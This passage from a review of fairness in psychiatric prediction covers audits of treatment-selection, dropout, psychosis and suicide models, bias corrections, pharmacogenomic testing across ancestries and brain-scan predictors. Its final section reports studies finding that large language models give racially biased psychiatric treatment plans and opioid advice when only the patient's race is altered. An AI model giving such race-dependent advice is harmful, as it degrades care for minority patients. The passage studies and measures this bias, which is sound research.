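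A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026, HHS made a change that may matter more for audits by race. Under its revised rules for Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, organisations are no longer liable for unequal effects that they didn't intend, but HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

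LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 draws its ban on racial discrimination from that law, so it is unclear whether the department would act against a hospital whose model unintentionally made more errors for Black patients. The department also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach under-served groups. A hospital that corrected such errors by setting a different cut-off for each race would therefore probably face more legal risk than before.

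## What subgroup audits of psychiatric models have found

Researchers have audited few psychiatric models for unequal errors across patient groups, and only some of the audited models predict how patients will respond to a treatment. The rest predict who will develop psychosis, become depressed or attempt suicide. Services use these forecasts to decide whom to help rather than which treatment to give, so audits of these models are indirect evidence about bias in treatment choice.

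### Antidepressants

Perlman and colleagues checked their six-drug depression model for one kind of bias: predicting worse outcomes for a group than its members actually have. For each race, sex and age group, they compared the average predicted chance of remission with the share of patients who remitted. The model did not underestimate any group's remission rate by more than 5%, the limit they had set.

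The sample was too small for this result to give much reassurance about ethnic minorities. Only 246 of the 5,032 patients were of African descent and 185 were Hispanic. The test set had 511 patients, so it probably included about 25 of African descent. About 43% of all patients remitted, and in a group of 25 with that remission rate, the observed rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A model that under-predicted this group's remission by 10 points would pass the check about three times in ten, and a perfectly calibrated model would fail it about as often. The training set had around 200 patients of African descent, but a check on them would be less informative because race was one of the model's inputs, so training would have pulled each group's average forecast towards its observed rate.

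The check also averages errors across drugs, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Suppose the model's forecasts for Black patients were 8 points too high on escitalopram and 8 points too low on venlafaxine, and equal numbers took each. The average error would be zero, but the model would recommend the wrong drug for many of them. Checking each drug separately would have left about four test patients of African descent per drug.

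Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, used insurance claims for 3.7 million Americans to predict whether a patient would stay on each antidepressant for ten weeks, their proxy for remission. They then compared two regressions for each drug among African American patients in All of Us, a US research database that over-samples minorities. One regression used the medical history events that predicted the outcome in the general population, and the other used events selected using African American patients' data.

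For nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, the population-specific regression explained 30% of the variation in outcome, compared with 9% for the general one. The next largest gain was for escitalopram, from 15% to 19%. For paroxetine, the population-specific regression did much worse than the general one, explaining 16% compared with 28%.

According to the paper's text, the general model was more accurate for 10 of the 14 drug categories, but its table shows this for only eight. For four drugs, the system now uses the model that is less accurate in the table. It uses the population-specific regression for trazodone, where the difference is small, and the general model for doxepin, escitalopram and mirtazapine. The table's entries for amitriptyline and fluoxetine are identical, including the number of patients, which suggests a copying error.

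The nortriptyline result comes from 804 courses of treatment, 277 of which counted as successful, and has no confidence interval. The researchers began with more than 40,000 possible medical history events, so with this few patients, some events will fit the outcome by chance. Unless the researchers tested the regressions on patients they hadn't used to choose the events, part of the increase from 9% to 30% is probably overfitting.

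Overfitting one drug's model can also distort the choice between drugs. An overfitted nortriptyline model makes forecasts that are too extreme, so it will give some patients a very high chance of doing well on the drug. The system recommends the drug with the highest forecast, and those patients would tend to get nortriptyline because its forecasts are the least reliable.

Alemi and colleagues did not report how well the general model fitted other patients in All of Us, so the study can't show that the model works worse for African Americans. The outcome is also open to label bias, because patients who stop a drug over its cost count as treatment failures.

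### Opioid addiction and benzodiazepines

Coutts and colleagues' comparison of White and non-White patients with schizophrenia was also inconclusive because the numbers were small. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used far more data, training four types of model on 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. The models used what clinics knew at admission to predict who would drop out, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69. Black patients accounted for 16% of these courses and White patients for the rest, because the team excluded smaller racial groups.

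All four models wrongly flagged Black patients more often than White patients, by 25 to 30 percentage points. The test data included about 17,000 courses of treatment for Black patients, so chance could explain only about one point of that gap. The table covers the most accurate model. Its dropout rates come from the paper's counts, and the other rows are calculated from those counts and the published gaps and ratios.

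| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 60% | 53% |
| Flagged, among those who dropped out | 79% | 56% |
| Flagged, among those who did not | 57% | 30% |
| Dropped out, among those flagged | 68% | 68% |
| Dropped out, among those not flagged | 43% | 42% |

The error rates don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models overestimate dropout among Black patients. The same share of flagged Black and White patients, 68%, dropped out. This is a real-data example of the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds, which arises here because Black patients dropped out somewhat more often. A direct test of overestimation would compare the average predicted risk among Black patients with their actual dropout rate of 60%.

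A 7-point difference in dropout rates produced a 27-point gap in false flags because the model is weak. When a model barely distinguishes between patients, most of its predictions are close to the average. Here the average was 54%, probably near the cut-off, so a small upward shift in one group's predictions would push many of its members above that cut-off.

Whether the gap harms Black patients depends on what a clinic does with the flag. If flagged patients get reminders, transport or a peer coach, the model flags 79% of the Black patients who need this help but only 56% of the White patients who do. If flagged patients must instead take every dose under supervision, more than half of the Black patients who would have stayed in treatment anyway are needlessly restricted.

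The data count patients as not having dropped out if the clinic expelled them for breaking rules or if they went to prison. If either happens more often to Black patients, the data understate how many of them lost their treatment. The records also don't distinguish between methadone, buprenorphine and naltrexone, so the models can't help anyone choose among these drugs.

Researchers at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands found that a model predicting repeat benzodiazepine prescriptions was biased in favour of men, according to *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence*. The disparate impact was 0.793, just below the usual minimum of 0.8, meaning that women got the favourable prediction 79% as often as men. This ratio compares only predictions, not outcomes, so it isn't evidence that the model made more mistakes about women. An accurate model would produce a similar ratio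 if doctors prescribed these drugs to women more often, perhaps by copying an inequality in prescribing.

### Psychosis risk and clinicians' own forecasts

The best comparison between models and clinicians comes from psychosis prevention. *Algorithmic fairness in precision psychiatry* (Şahin, Kambeitz-Ilankovic and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 published models on patients in PRONIA, a study in Europe and Australia that followed people for 18 months. Eleven of the models predicted psychosis, and two predicted how well patients would function socially and at work or school. Clinicians had also made forecasts for these patients, so the team could apply the same fairness criteria to both.

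All seven psychosis models developed on other patients falsely flagged less educated people more often than more educated people, and so did the clinicians. The difference was statistically significant in three of the models, where the false-positive rate was 1.6 to 2.4 times as high for less educated people. Rates of psychosis did not differ significantly by education, so a difference in base rates is a less likely explanation here than in the opioid study.

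None of the models used years of education as a predictor, but the three with significant gaps used closely related measures, such as verbal IQ, adjustment at school, or tests of verbal memory and mental speed. Clinicians may have known that low educational attainment is an established risk factor for psychosis and relied on it too heavily.

The models that predicted functioning wrongly forecast good outcomes more often for women than for men, while clinicians wrongly forecast poor outcomes more often for women. None of the gender differences was statistically significant.

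Şahin and colleagues found no sign that the models were systematically more biased than the clinicians. That comparison is needed to decide whether a model adds a new risk, but the result is imprecise. Of the 64 ratios they calculated for education, 34 fell outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25, yet only four were statistically significant. This suggests that the groups were too small to measure precisely either the ratios or any difference between models and clinicians. The team could not examine ethnicity because too few participants had non-European backgrounds. They also did not test what happens when a clinician sees a model's forecast, which might correct the shared bias or reinforce it.

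### Suicide risk

Two audits of suicide models reached very different results for American Indian patients. For *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe and its local health service. They tested two existing models on the records of 16,835 adults, of whom 324 had attempted suicide and 37 had died by suicide. The models' earlier validation data had included few American Indian patients or none on record.

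For suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit, the model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, had an AUC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.85). The model from Vanderbilt University had an AUC of 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72). The service's existing screening, which combined questionnaires with any record of suicidal thoughts or past attempts, had an AUC of 0.66.

The Vanderbilt model used more than 700 features, many of them billing and medication codes. Haroz and colleagues suspect that these codes depend on how a particular health system keeps its records. Body mass index was the model's third most important feature at Vanderbilt but ranked 810th in the Apache data. The better model used fewer features, chosen because researchers already knew them to be risk or protective factors.

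The AUC exaggerates that model's advantage over screening. At its only cut-off, screening identified 37% of the visits that preceded an attempt, and staff would have had to assess 39 flagged visits to find one of them. At the same sensitivity, they would have had to assess 50 with the better model, though the intervals overlap. Unlike screening, the model can also be used at a lower cut-off, where it could identify 70% of these visits, but staff would have to assess 123 flagged visits for each one found.

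The study could not measure a racial gap because nearly everyone who attempted suicide was American Indian, which left no comparison group. Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021) did measure one in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, using nearly 14 million mental health visits to seven American health systems. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.83 for White patients and 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. It also identified a much smaller share of suicides among Black patients than among White patients. These gaps are large enough to detect, but their size is very uncertain because only 21 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 65 by Black patients preceded a suicide within 90 days.

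Haroz and colleagues' better model had an AUC of 0.86 for suicide deaths, far above the 0.60 in Coley and colleagues' study. Part of the difference probably comes from which patients were in the data. Coley and colleagues studied only mental health visits, where most patients have a psychiatric diagnosis and the model has to rank them against one another. The Apache data covered most kinds of medical visit, so a model could do well largely by separating patients with depression or addiction from everyone else. A diagnosis of depression was the most important feature in Haroz and colleagues' model. A difference in AUC between two populations can therefore reflect the mix of patients as much as their ethnicity.

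### Corrections and what they cost

Developers can try to correct an unequal model before, during or after training. Reweighing is the commonest method of changing the data beforehand. It counts some patients as more than one person and others as less, so that group membership no longer predicts the outcome in the training data. The weight for a patient in group a with outcome y is:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

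In the opioid data, 15.8% of patients were Black, 54.1% of all patients dropped out, and 9.5% of all patients were Black and dropped out. Each Black patient who dropped out gets a weight of (0.158 × 0.541) / 0.095, or about 0.90, and each Black patient who did not drop out gets 1.15. After weighting, the dropout rate is 54% in both groups.

Wang and colleagues compared reweighing with limiting unequal error rates during training and with setting a separate cut-off for each race without changing the model. The table gives results for their most accurate type of model, which they also trained to predict who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. The gaps are the differences in false-positive rates between Black and White patients, in percentage points.

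| Correction | Gap, dropout | Accuracy, dropout | Gap, staying 180 days | Accuracy, staying 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 62.6% | 13 to 15 | 65.9% |
| Reweighing | 3.2 | 62.5% | 5.0 | 65.8% |
| Limit during training | 4.5 | 63.4% | 0.8 | 65.7% |
| Separate cut-offs | 1.4 | 62.4% | 0.5 | 62.6% |

Wang and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but for race the first two corrections barely reduced overall accuracy. Separate cut-offs reduced accuracy by 3 points for the second outcome. Predicting that nobody will stay beyond 180 days would be right 61% of the time, so that correction removed most of the model's small advantage over this baseline. Separate cut-offs also worked badly with neural networks, where they left a 20-point gap in false flags for dropout.

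The correction can disadvantage Black patients in a way that overall accuracy does not show. The published figures imply that, after reweighing, the model flagged roughly 60% of the Black patients who dropped out, down from 79%. If a flag brings extra support, nearly one in five of the Black patients who needed it would lose it. Because dropout is more common among Black patients, equal error rates also require a Black patient to have a higher predicted risk than a White patient to be flagged. A clinic that uses the flag to offer help might reasonably prefer the uncorrected model.

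In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) tested five bias corrections in four populations and found that the drawbacks of correction varied with the data. Their models predicted who had or would develop depression, not who would respond to treatment. They measured bias as the gap in sensitivity between groups.

| Population | People | With depression | Balanced accuracy before correction |
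|---|---|---|---|
| American children at varying risk of maltreatment, followed to age 18 | 911 | 363 | 62% |
| French university students | 4,184 | 528 | 62% |
| American national survey | 36,259 | 3,168 | 72% |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | 18,112 | 73% |

In three of the four populations, the models were significantly better at identifying depressed women than depressed men. The gap was 41 points in the smallest study, 17 in the American survey and 11 in UK Biobank. The exception was the French students, among whom depression was about as common in men as in women. Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with income. Models trained on data with more depression in one group were more likely to predict it in that group and missed more cases in others.

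Reweighing usually narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. In the American survey, it reduced the gap in sensitivity between income groups from 25 points to 9. In the smallest study, which had 911 people, every correction for sex substantially lowered balanced accuracy, probably because the sample was too small for the model to learn much apart from sex.

The team's own method came out best most often, in 18 of 32 comparisons. It lowers the cut-off for groups whose depression the model tends to miss and leaves the other groups' cut-offs unchanged. The scoring favoured this method because the team judged fairness only by gaps in sensitivity, which the method directly targets. The method also produces more false alarms in the groups it is meant to help. That may be acceptable when a false alarm leads to a conversation with a family doctor, but much less so when it leads to a drug with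 serious side effects.

Correcting a model's bias on one characteristic often made it less fair on another. A developer who reweighs the training data by sex therefore needs to repeat the audit by ethnicity and income.

Recalibration changes predicted probabilities to match local outcomes. Haroz and colleagues found both suicide models badly calibrated in the Apache data and fixed this with isotonic regression, which replaces each prediction with the outcome rate observed among patients who had similar predictions. Because this never reverses the order of the predictions, it barely reduces a model's ability to rank patients by risk, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

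The same property limits recalibration in a treatment-selection model. If a developer corrects all of Ama's forecasts with one such curve, escitalopram still ranks above venlafaxine. Only a separate curve for each drug could change the recommendation, and fitting those curves for a minority group would require many patients from that group on every drug.

Separate models for each group need even more data, as the doubtful nortriptyline result illustrates. Wang and colleagues add that racial categories overlap and have no clear boundaries, so a developer would have to assign people of mixed heritage to a model that may not suit them.

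### Whether a model should use race

Deleting race, the simplest correction, doesn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed race and the other sensitive characteristics, the models' accuracy hardly changed, but gaps between groups remained. In Dang and colleagues' study, deleting the sensitive characteristic was not the best of the five corrections in any of the 32 comparisons. Other features, such as employment, carry much of the same information.

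Opponents of using race can argue from the same result that if accuracy barely depends on race, a developer loses little accuracy by leaving it out. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models used race as a proxy for the effects of poverty and poor access to care, neither of which was measured. Including race can also encourage doctors to see these effects as biological. Racial categories are also inconsistent. Some of the trials that Perlman and colleagues pooled recorded Native Americans separately, while others may have counted them as "other".

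The main argument for including race in a model is that the data often lack the factors it stands in for. Perlman and colleagues found that race was an important predictor of remission and think it may reflect social conditions that their trials did not record. They point to STAR*D, where Black patients had lower remission rates than White patients, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for social factors. A later analysis attributed much of the remaining difference to genetic ancestry. If a group does respond differently to a drug, a model with no information about group membership will recommend the drug that works best for the majority, as in the earlier two-drug example.

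A treatment-selection model needs race only if race changes which drug is best, but both sides argue mostly about the accuracy of forecasts. If race only stands in for a prognostic factor such as poverty, including it makes the forecasts more accurate without improving any recommendation. Including race could even do harm if a doctor tries less hard after seeing a poor forecast for a Black patient.

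Race might instead mark a real difference in response to particular drugs, but the available data include too few patients to estimate it. Perlman and colleagues had 246 patients of African descent, or about 41 per drug. With groups that small, the difference in remission rates between two drugs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, more than twice the 5 points that separated Ama's first two options. A flexible model given race as an input could reorder the drugs for Black patients because of chance results in a few dozen people.

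For now, the case for using race to choose between antidepressants is weak, and measuring income, education and housing directly would be better. Developers should still record race, because nobody can audit a model by race without it. Audits should also cover patients whose race is missing. In Coley and colleagues' data, the AUC for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity was only 0.64, and in UK Biobank, Dang and colleagues' model was least sensitive for people who did not know their ethnicity or preferred not to give it.

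## Genetic tests and brain scans as predictors across ancestries

Race may matter to drug choice partly because it is linked to inherited differences in how the body handles drugs. Genetic tests can measure some of those differences directly, and researchers hope brain scans will reveal others. Either could make race unnecessary as an input to a model. But most of the data behind both come from people of European ancestry, and the genetic variants people carry depend partly on where their ancestors lived.

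### From genotype to prescription

Genetic tests that guide antidepressant treatment rely mostly on two genes, CYP2D6 and CYP2C19, which encode liver enzymes that break down many psychiatric drugs. Everyone inherits two copies of each gene, and geneticists label the versions with a star and a number. CYP2D6\*1 works normally, \*10 works slowly and \*4 doesn't work at all. In a patient with two poorly working copies, a standard dose reaches a higher blood level and is more likely to cause side effects. If a patient has extra working copies, the same dose may never reach an effective level.

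*Pharmacogenomics in Psychiatry Practice* reports that, among Japanese patients taking paroxetine, the maximum rate at which they could clear the drug averaged 44 mg a day in carriers of \*10 and 68 mg a day in other patients. A typical carrier on 40 mg a day would be close to their limit, where a small increase in dose raises the blood level steeply.

A prescribing algorithm turns CYP2D6 results into advice in four steps:

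1. The laboratory checks the gene for a list of known variants and names the patient's two copies.
2. Each copy gets an activity value, such as 1 for \*1, 0.5 for \*17 or \*29, 0.25 for \*10 and 0 for \*4.
3. The algorithm adds the two values. A total of 0 means a poor metaboliser, less than 1.25 an intermediate one, 1.25 to 2.25 a normal one, and anything higher an ultrarapid one.
4. It looks up each drug for that type of metaboliser and sorts the drugs into categories.

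In the Italian trial reported in *Does pharmacogenetic testing optimize antidepressant effectiveness in major depressive disorder?* (Minelli, Barlati and colleagues, 2025), the categories were green for "use as directed", yellow for caution and red for extreme caution. GeneSight, an American commercial test, uses a proprietary formula to combine several genes into one rating per drug. Combining genes makes sense because more than one enzyme may clear a drug. For example, a patient with slow CYP2D6 may still clear citalopram normally if CYP2C19 is fast.

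Experts set the activity values by judgement and revise them. *CYP2D6 as an Emerging Endogenous Oxidative Stress Modulator in Cardiovascular Disease* notes that the value for \*10 was lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, which moved some carriers towards the intermediate category. Such a revision affects far more people in East Asia than in Europe.

### Variants that a panel leaves out

*CYP2D6 and CYP2C19 Variant Coverage of Commercial Antidepressant Pharmacogenomic Testing Panels* (Forbes, Hopwood and Bousman, 2023) compares four tests sold in the Australian state of Victoria. No two covered the same set of variants. The table shows how common some important variants are, as a percentage of all copies of the gene in each population.

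| Variant | European | Sub-Saharan African | African American or Afro-Caribbean | South or Central Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP2D6\*4 (no activity) | 18.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| CYP2D6\*10 (reduced) | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 7.6% | 42.8% |
| CYP2D6\*17 (reduced) | 0.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CYP2D6\*29 (reduced) | 0.1% | 10.8% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CYP2C19\*2 (no activity) | 14.7% | 15.7% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 28.4% |

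One of the four tests did not look for \*29. A laboratory that finds none of the variants on its list reports the gene copy as \*1, so a variant that isn't on the list is reported as normal. Suppose Ama has one copy of \*17 and one of \*29. Her true score is 1, so she is an intermediate metaboliser. The test without \*29 would give her a score of 1.5, which is classed as normal, and her doctor would have no reason to start with a lower dose.

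About one in six African Americans carries \*29, but most carriers would still get the right category, usually because their other copy of the gene works normally. Based on the database frequencies, a test that leaves out \*29 would wrongly classify about 5% of African Americans as normal, compared with about 0.03% of Europeans. Adding \*29 to the panel would fix this error. Even reading the whole gene leaves some patients without a clear result, because nobody knows what many of the rarer variants do. These variants are more common in African and South Asian populations than in European ones.

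### Race as a stand-in for genotype

Some population differences are large enough that a doctor might consider prescribing by race. The two main inactive variants of CYP2C19 would make about 2% of Europeans and 13% of East Asians poor metabolisers.

Race is nevertheless a poor stand-in for genotype. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Population Pharmacogenomics*, \*10 accounts for 7% of CYP2D6 copies in India, 38% in Japan, 47% in China and 52% in the Philippines. A form with a single box for "Asian" would group all these people together. Even among Filipinos, about 23% would have no copy of \*10 and 27% would have two, so a doctor who lowered everyone's dose would underdose many patients. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* that the PETRUSHKA tool uses ethnicity, but not genotype, as a predictor.

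A metaboliser category can also mean different things in different populations. An editorial, *Precision psychiatry from a pharmacogenetics perspective*, cites research suggesting that poor metabolisers need 45% less risperidone than usual if they are White but only 26% less if they are Asian. Part of this difference may come from the normal metabolisers they are compared with. Someone with one \*1 allele and one \*10 allele counts as normal, and the table's frequencies imply that more than half of East Asians in the normal category have that combination. If people with that combination clear risperidone somewhat slowly, the gap between normal and poor metabolisers will be smaller among East Asians.

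*Metabolic activity of CYP2C19 and CYP2D6 on antidepressant response* found no difference between European and East Asian patients in how CYP2C19 metaboliser type affected response. East Asians made up only 9% of the sample, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Trials of gene-guided prescribing

Testing is useful only if patients do better when doctors see the results. The three trials in the table randomised patients to gene-guided or usual treatment. Remission rates are for week 8. The racial breakdown covers everyone enrolled, except in GUIDED, where it covers the main analysis group.

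| Trial | Patients assessed at week 8 | Race | Remission with test | Remission without test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDED (United States) | 1,167 | 81% White, 15% Black, 2% Asian | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| PRIME Care (US veterans) | 1,668 | 69% White, 18% Black, 3% Asian or Pacific Islander | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| PANDORA (Italy) | 236 | All White | 37.6% | 41.4% |

On GUIDED's main outcome, symptoms fell by 27.2% with testing and 24.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (Greden, Parikh and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of pharmacogenomics on clinical outcomes in major depressive disorder*). The better remission rate was a secondary outcome, and *Pharmacogenomic testing for antidepressant treatment selection* questions how much such results are worth once the main one has failed. Several of the GUIDED paper's authors worked for the company that makes the test.

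The PRIME Care trial used the same test. Oslin, Lynch and colleagues (2022) found in *Effect of Pharmacogenomic Testing for Drug-Gene Interactions on Medication Selection and Remission* that 59% of treated patients received a drug with no predicted gene interaction when testing was used, compared with 26% under usual care. Averaged over 24 weeks, remission was 2.8 percentage points higher with testing. At week 24, the rates were 17.2% with testing and 16.0% under usual care, and the difference was no longer significant.

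Testing reduced the share of patients taking a drug with a substantial predicted interaction from 20% to 11%. If those 9 in 100 patients accounted for the whole 2.8-point gain in remission, their remission rate would have had to rise by about 30 points, which is implausible. Some of the gain may have come from avoiding milder interactions, or from patients' and doctors' expectations, since both knew who had received test results.

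PANDORA found no overall benefit from testing. Its more severely ill patients improved more with testing by week 8, but not by week 12. *Psychiatric pharmacogenomics*, a 2026 review, counts PANDORA among trials that reported better response or remission, contrary to the trial's overall results. In a Canadian trial, *Clinical utility of combinatorial pharmacogenomic testing in depression*, remission was 15.7% with testing and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of pharmacogenomics testing guiding on clinical outcomes in major depressive disorder*, pooled eight trials and estimated that testing multiplied the odds of response at week 8 by 1.32. If 20% of patients would respond under usual care, about 25% would respond with testing.

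Neither large American trial found a significant difference in benefit by race, but neither could have detected a moderate one. GUIDED compared White patients with everyone else. Judging by the size of the groups, the 95% interval for the difference in benefit extends nearly 9 points either side of the estimate, about three times the average effect of testing. For Black and White patients in PRIME Care, the interval extends about 6 points either side, twice the average effect. Race did predict remission in PRIME Care, but this doesn't establish that race changes the benefit of testing.

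The evidence is weakest for East Asians, although \*10 is most common among them. GUIDED included 29 Asian patients, and PRIME Care included 55 Asian or Pacific Islander patients. A trial in China, *Preliminary Clinical Investigation of Combinatorial Pharmacogenomic Testing*, found no advantage for guided treatment, but it had only about 70 patients.

### Polygenic scores

CYP2D6 tests look at a few variants with known effects on an enzyme. A polygenic score adds up thousands of variants, each with a tiny statistical link to an illness or outcome:

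score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the variant's weight. Researchers estimate the weights by comparing the genomes of many people with and without the illness, most of whom have been of European ancestry.

Accuracy falls in other populations partly because the variants in the score are often markers. A marker may have no effect itself but lie close to a variant that does, so people usually inherit the two together. Over many generations, the shuffling of DNA separates some of these pairs, and which pairs stay together differs between populations. A marker captures a share of the causal variant's influence equal to the square of their correlation. If the correlation is 0.9 in the training population and 0.5 in another, that share falls from 81% to 25%.

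A variant's contribution to the variation between people also depends on its frequency. A variant that makes up a share p of gene copies and has effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β², so a variant at 40% contributes about five times as much as one at 5% with the same effect. A variant that is common in West Africa but almost absent in Europe would get no reliable weight from European data, however strong its effect.

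Both problems grow gradually with genetic distance, so two people who report the same race can get scores of different accuracy. The average score can also differ between populations simply because variant frequencies differ, so a high-risk cut-off chosen in Europeans may flag far too many or too few people in other populations.

Even in European populations, published genetic scores for schizophrenia and depression explain less than a tenth of the variation in people's underlying risk. If a score explained 6% in Europeans and lost three quarters of its accuracy in another group, it would explain 1.5% there, too little to guide anyone's care. A score for illness risk also doesn't directly show which drug to choose. A score for choosing drugs would need weights estimated from patients' responses to particular drugs, and *Psychiatric pharmacogenomics* reports that polygenic models of response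 have had limited replication.

### Brain connectivity

The most direct test of brain scans as predictors across racial groups examined behaviour rather than response to treatment. *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) used scans of 948 American adults from the Human Connectome Project and 5,351 children aged 9 to 11 from the ABCD study. White participants made up 76% of the first dataset and 56% of the second. The scans measured how activity in each of 419 brain regions rose and fell with activity in the others while people rested. Models used these patterns to predict scores for memory, reading, personality, behavioural problems and other traits.

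The team matched each African American participant with a White American on behavioural score, age, sex and movement in the scanner, so that differences in these would not be mistaken for an effect of race on accuracy. They trained the models on data from all racial groups, then compared errors within the matched pairs, using only people who were not in the training data.

In adults, prediction errors were significantly larger for African Americans on 42 of 51 measures and for White Americans on none. In children, errors were larger for African Americans on 20 of 36 measures and for White Americans on five. These counts include many measures that the models could barely predict for anyone. Among the measures they predicted reasonably well, errors were larger for African Americans on five of six in adults and four of ten in children.

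Li and colleagues then changed the training sample, using equal numbers of children each time. The adult dataset had too few African Americans for this experiment.

| Children in the training sample | Measures predicted better in White children | Measures predicted better in African American children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Half of each | 22 | 5 | 9 |
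| African American only | 18 | 8 | 10 |

Training on African American children improved predictions for them. But even models trained without any White children predicted more measures better in White children than in African American children, so under-representation in the training sample can't be the whole explanation.

In the children's data, models also tended to overestimate social problems, rule-breaking and aggression more in African Americans, and to underestimate their cognitive scores more. If a clinic used such predictions to help diagnose behavioural disorders, African American children would probably get more false positives.

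### Biology, measurement and circumstance

Measurement problems could explain some of the remaining gap. Before analysis, software fits each scan to a template brain, and the common templates come mostly from people of European descent. The map used to divide the cortex into regions also came from a mostly White sample. A poor fit would add noise to African Americans' scans, regardless of whose data trained the model. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, electrodes make worse contact through thick, tightly curled hair.

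The behavioural tests may also be less valid for some groups, and the choice of accuracy measure affects the result. African American adults' scores varied more on some traits, which tends to produce larger errors. Measuring accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual scores instead changed the results for 13 of the adult measures.

Social circumstances could affect both the scans and the scores. Schooling, neighbourhood safety, nutrition and health care differ on average between Black and White Americans, and matching people on a few recorded characteristics doesn't remove all of these differences. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of biological differences between the groups' brains.

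For drug metabolism, researchers can separate the explanations more easily because they can measure the drug in the blood. If Black and White patients with the same genotype result have different blood levels on the same dose, the test may have missed a variant, or the groups may differ in which other medicines they take or how often they miss tablets. If their blood levels match but their recovery doesn't, metabolism isn't the cause, and poverty, access to care or the illness itself becomes a more likely explanation.

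Brain scans offer no equivalent intermediate step, so researchers would have to compare groups within large treatment trials. No study like Li and colleagues' seems to have used treatment response as the outcome. The two antidepressant trials behind the scan and electrical-activity models described earlier had too few Black patients for such a study.

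## Experiments that change a patient's race or income in prompts to language models

Li and colleagues could not separate biology from measurement and circumstance, because all three can differ between real groups of people. Researchers can avoid that problem when they test a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT. The model works from a written description of the patient, so researchers can change the patient's race and leave every other word alone. Doctors can ask a language model for a diagnosis or a treatment plan, but it doesn't calculate a chance of remission on each drug the way a treatment-selection model does.

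### How an altered-case audit works

An altered-case audit has four steps:

1. Write a case with fixed clinical facts and a fixed question.
2. Make copies that differ in one social detail, such as a stated race or income, or a name that suggests race.
3. Run every copy several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
4. Compare the average advice for each version of the same case.

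Suppose a model recommends escitalopram in 80% of runs for Ama and in 95% for a White woman with the same history. If there are enough runs to rule out chance, the change of race must have caused the difference. The audit can't show whether Ama would recover less often as a result, because the alternative drug might work equally well or her doctor might ignore the advice.

These experiments need to run each prompt more than once, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found that two runs of an identical prompt on a small Google model gave different answers about giving a strong opioid 17.9% of the time. When the patient's race or sex also changed, the answers differed 19.3% of the time. Researchers who ran each prompt only once could have attributed nearly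 all of that difference to race or sex. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, ran each prompt 25 times.

Counting changed answers can also hide a bias. If a model recommends a drug in 50% of runs for a White patient and 30% for a Black patient, its answers for the two patients will differ half the time when runs are paired at random. Two runs for the White patient will also differ half the time. Auditors will see the 20-point gap only if they compare how often the model recommends the drug for each patient.

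Some social details should change the advice. A patient with little money may need a cheaper drug, and one with limited English may need an interpreter. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* tested a model that reads patients' messages to identify why they might miss HIV medication. Adding race and gender changed its answer in 19% of cases, and 65% of those changes were towards social problems linked to stigma. The paper argues that these changes may be appropriate, but they could also be stereotyping, since the patients hadn't mentioned any new problem. Auditors can reduce such disputes by deciding in advance which answers may differ between patients. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), a reviewer labelled the medical questions whose answers should depend on who was asking.

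### Diagnoses and treatment plans

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) is one of the few audits to examine psychiatric treatment plans. The researchers gave ten cases covering five diagnoses to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3. Each case had a version with no mention of race, one with a name associated with Black Americans, and one that also stated the patient's race. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 outputs for bias.

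Treatment plans varied more than diagnoses. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that most diagnosis scores were 1.5 or below on a bias scale from 0 (least) to 3 (most). TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* reports that most models scored 2.0 or above for treatment in schizophrenia and anxiety. NewMes-15 was the most biased model overall and Gemini was the least.

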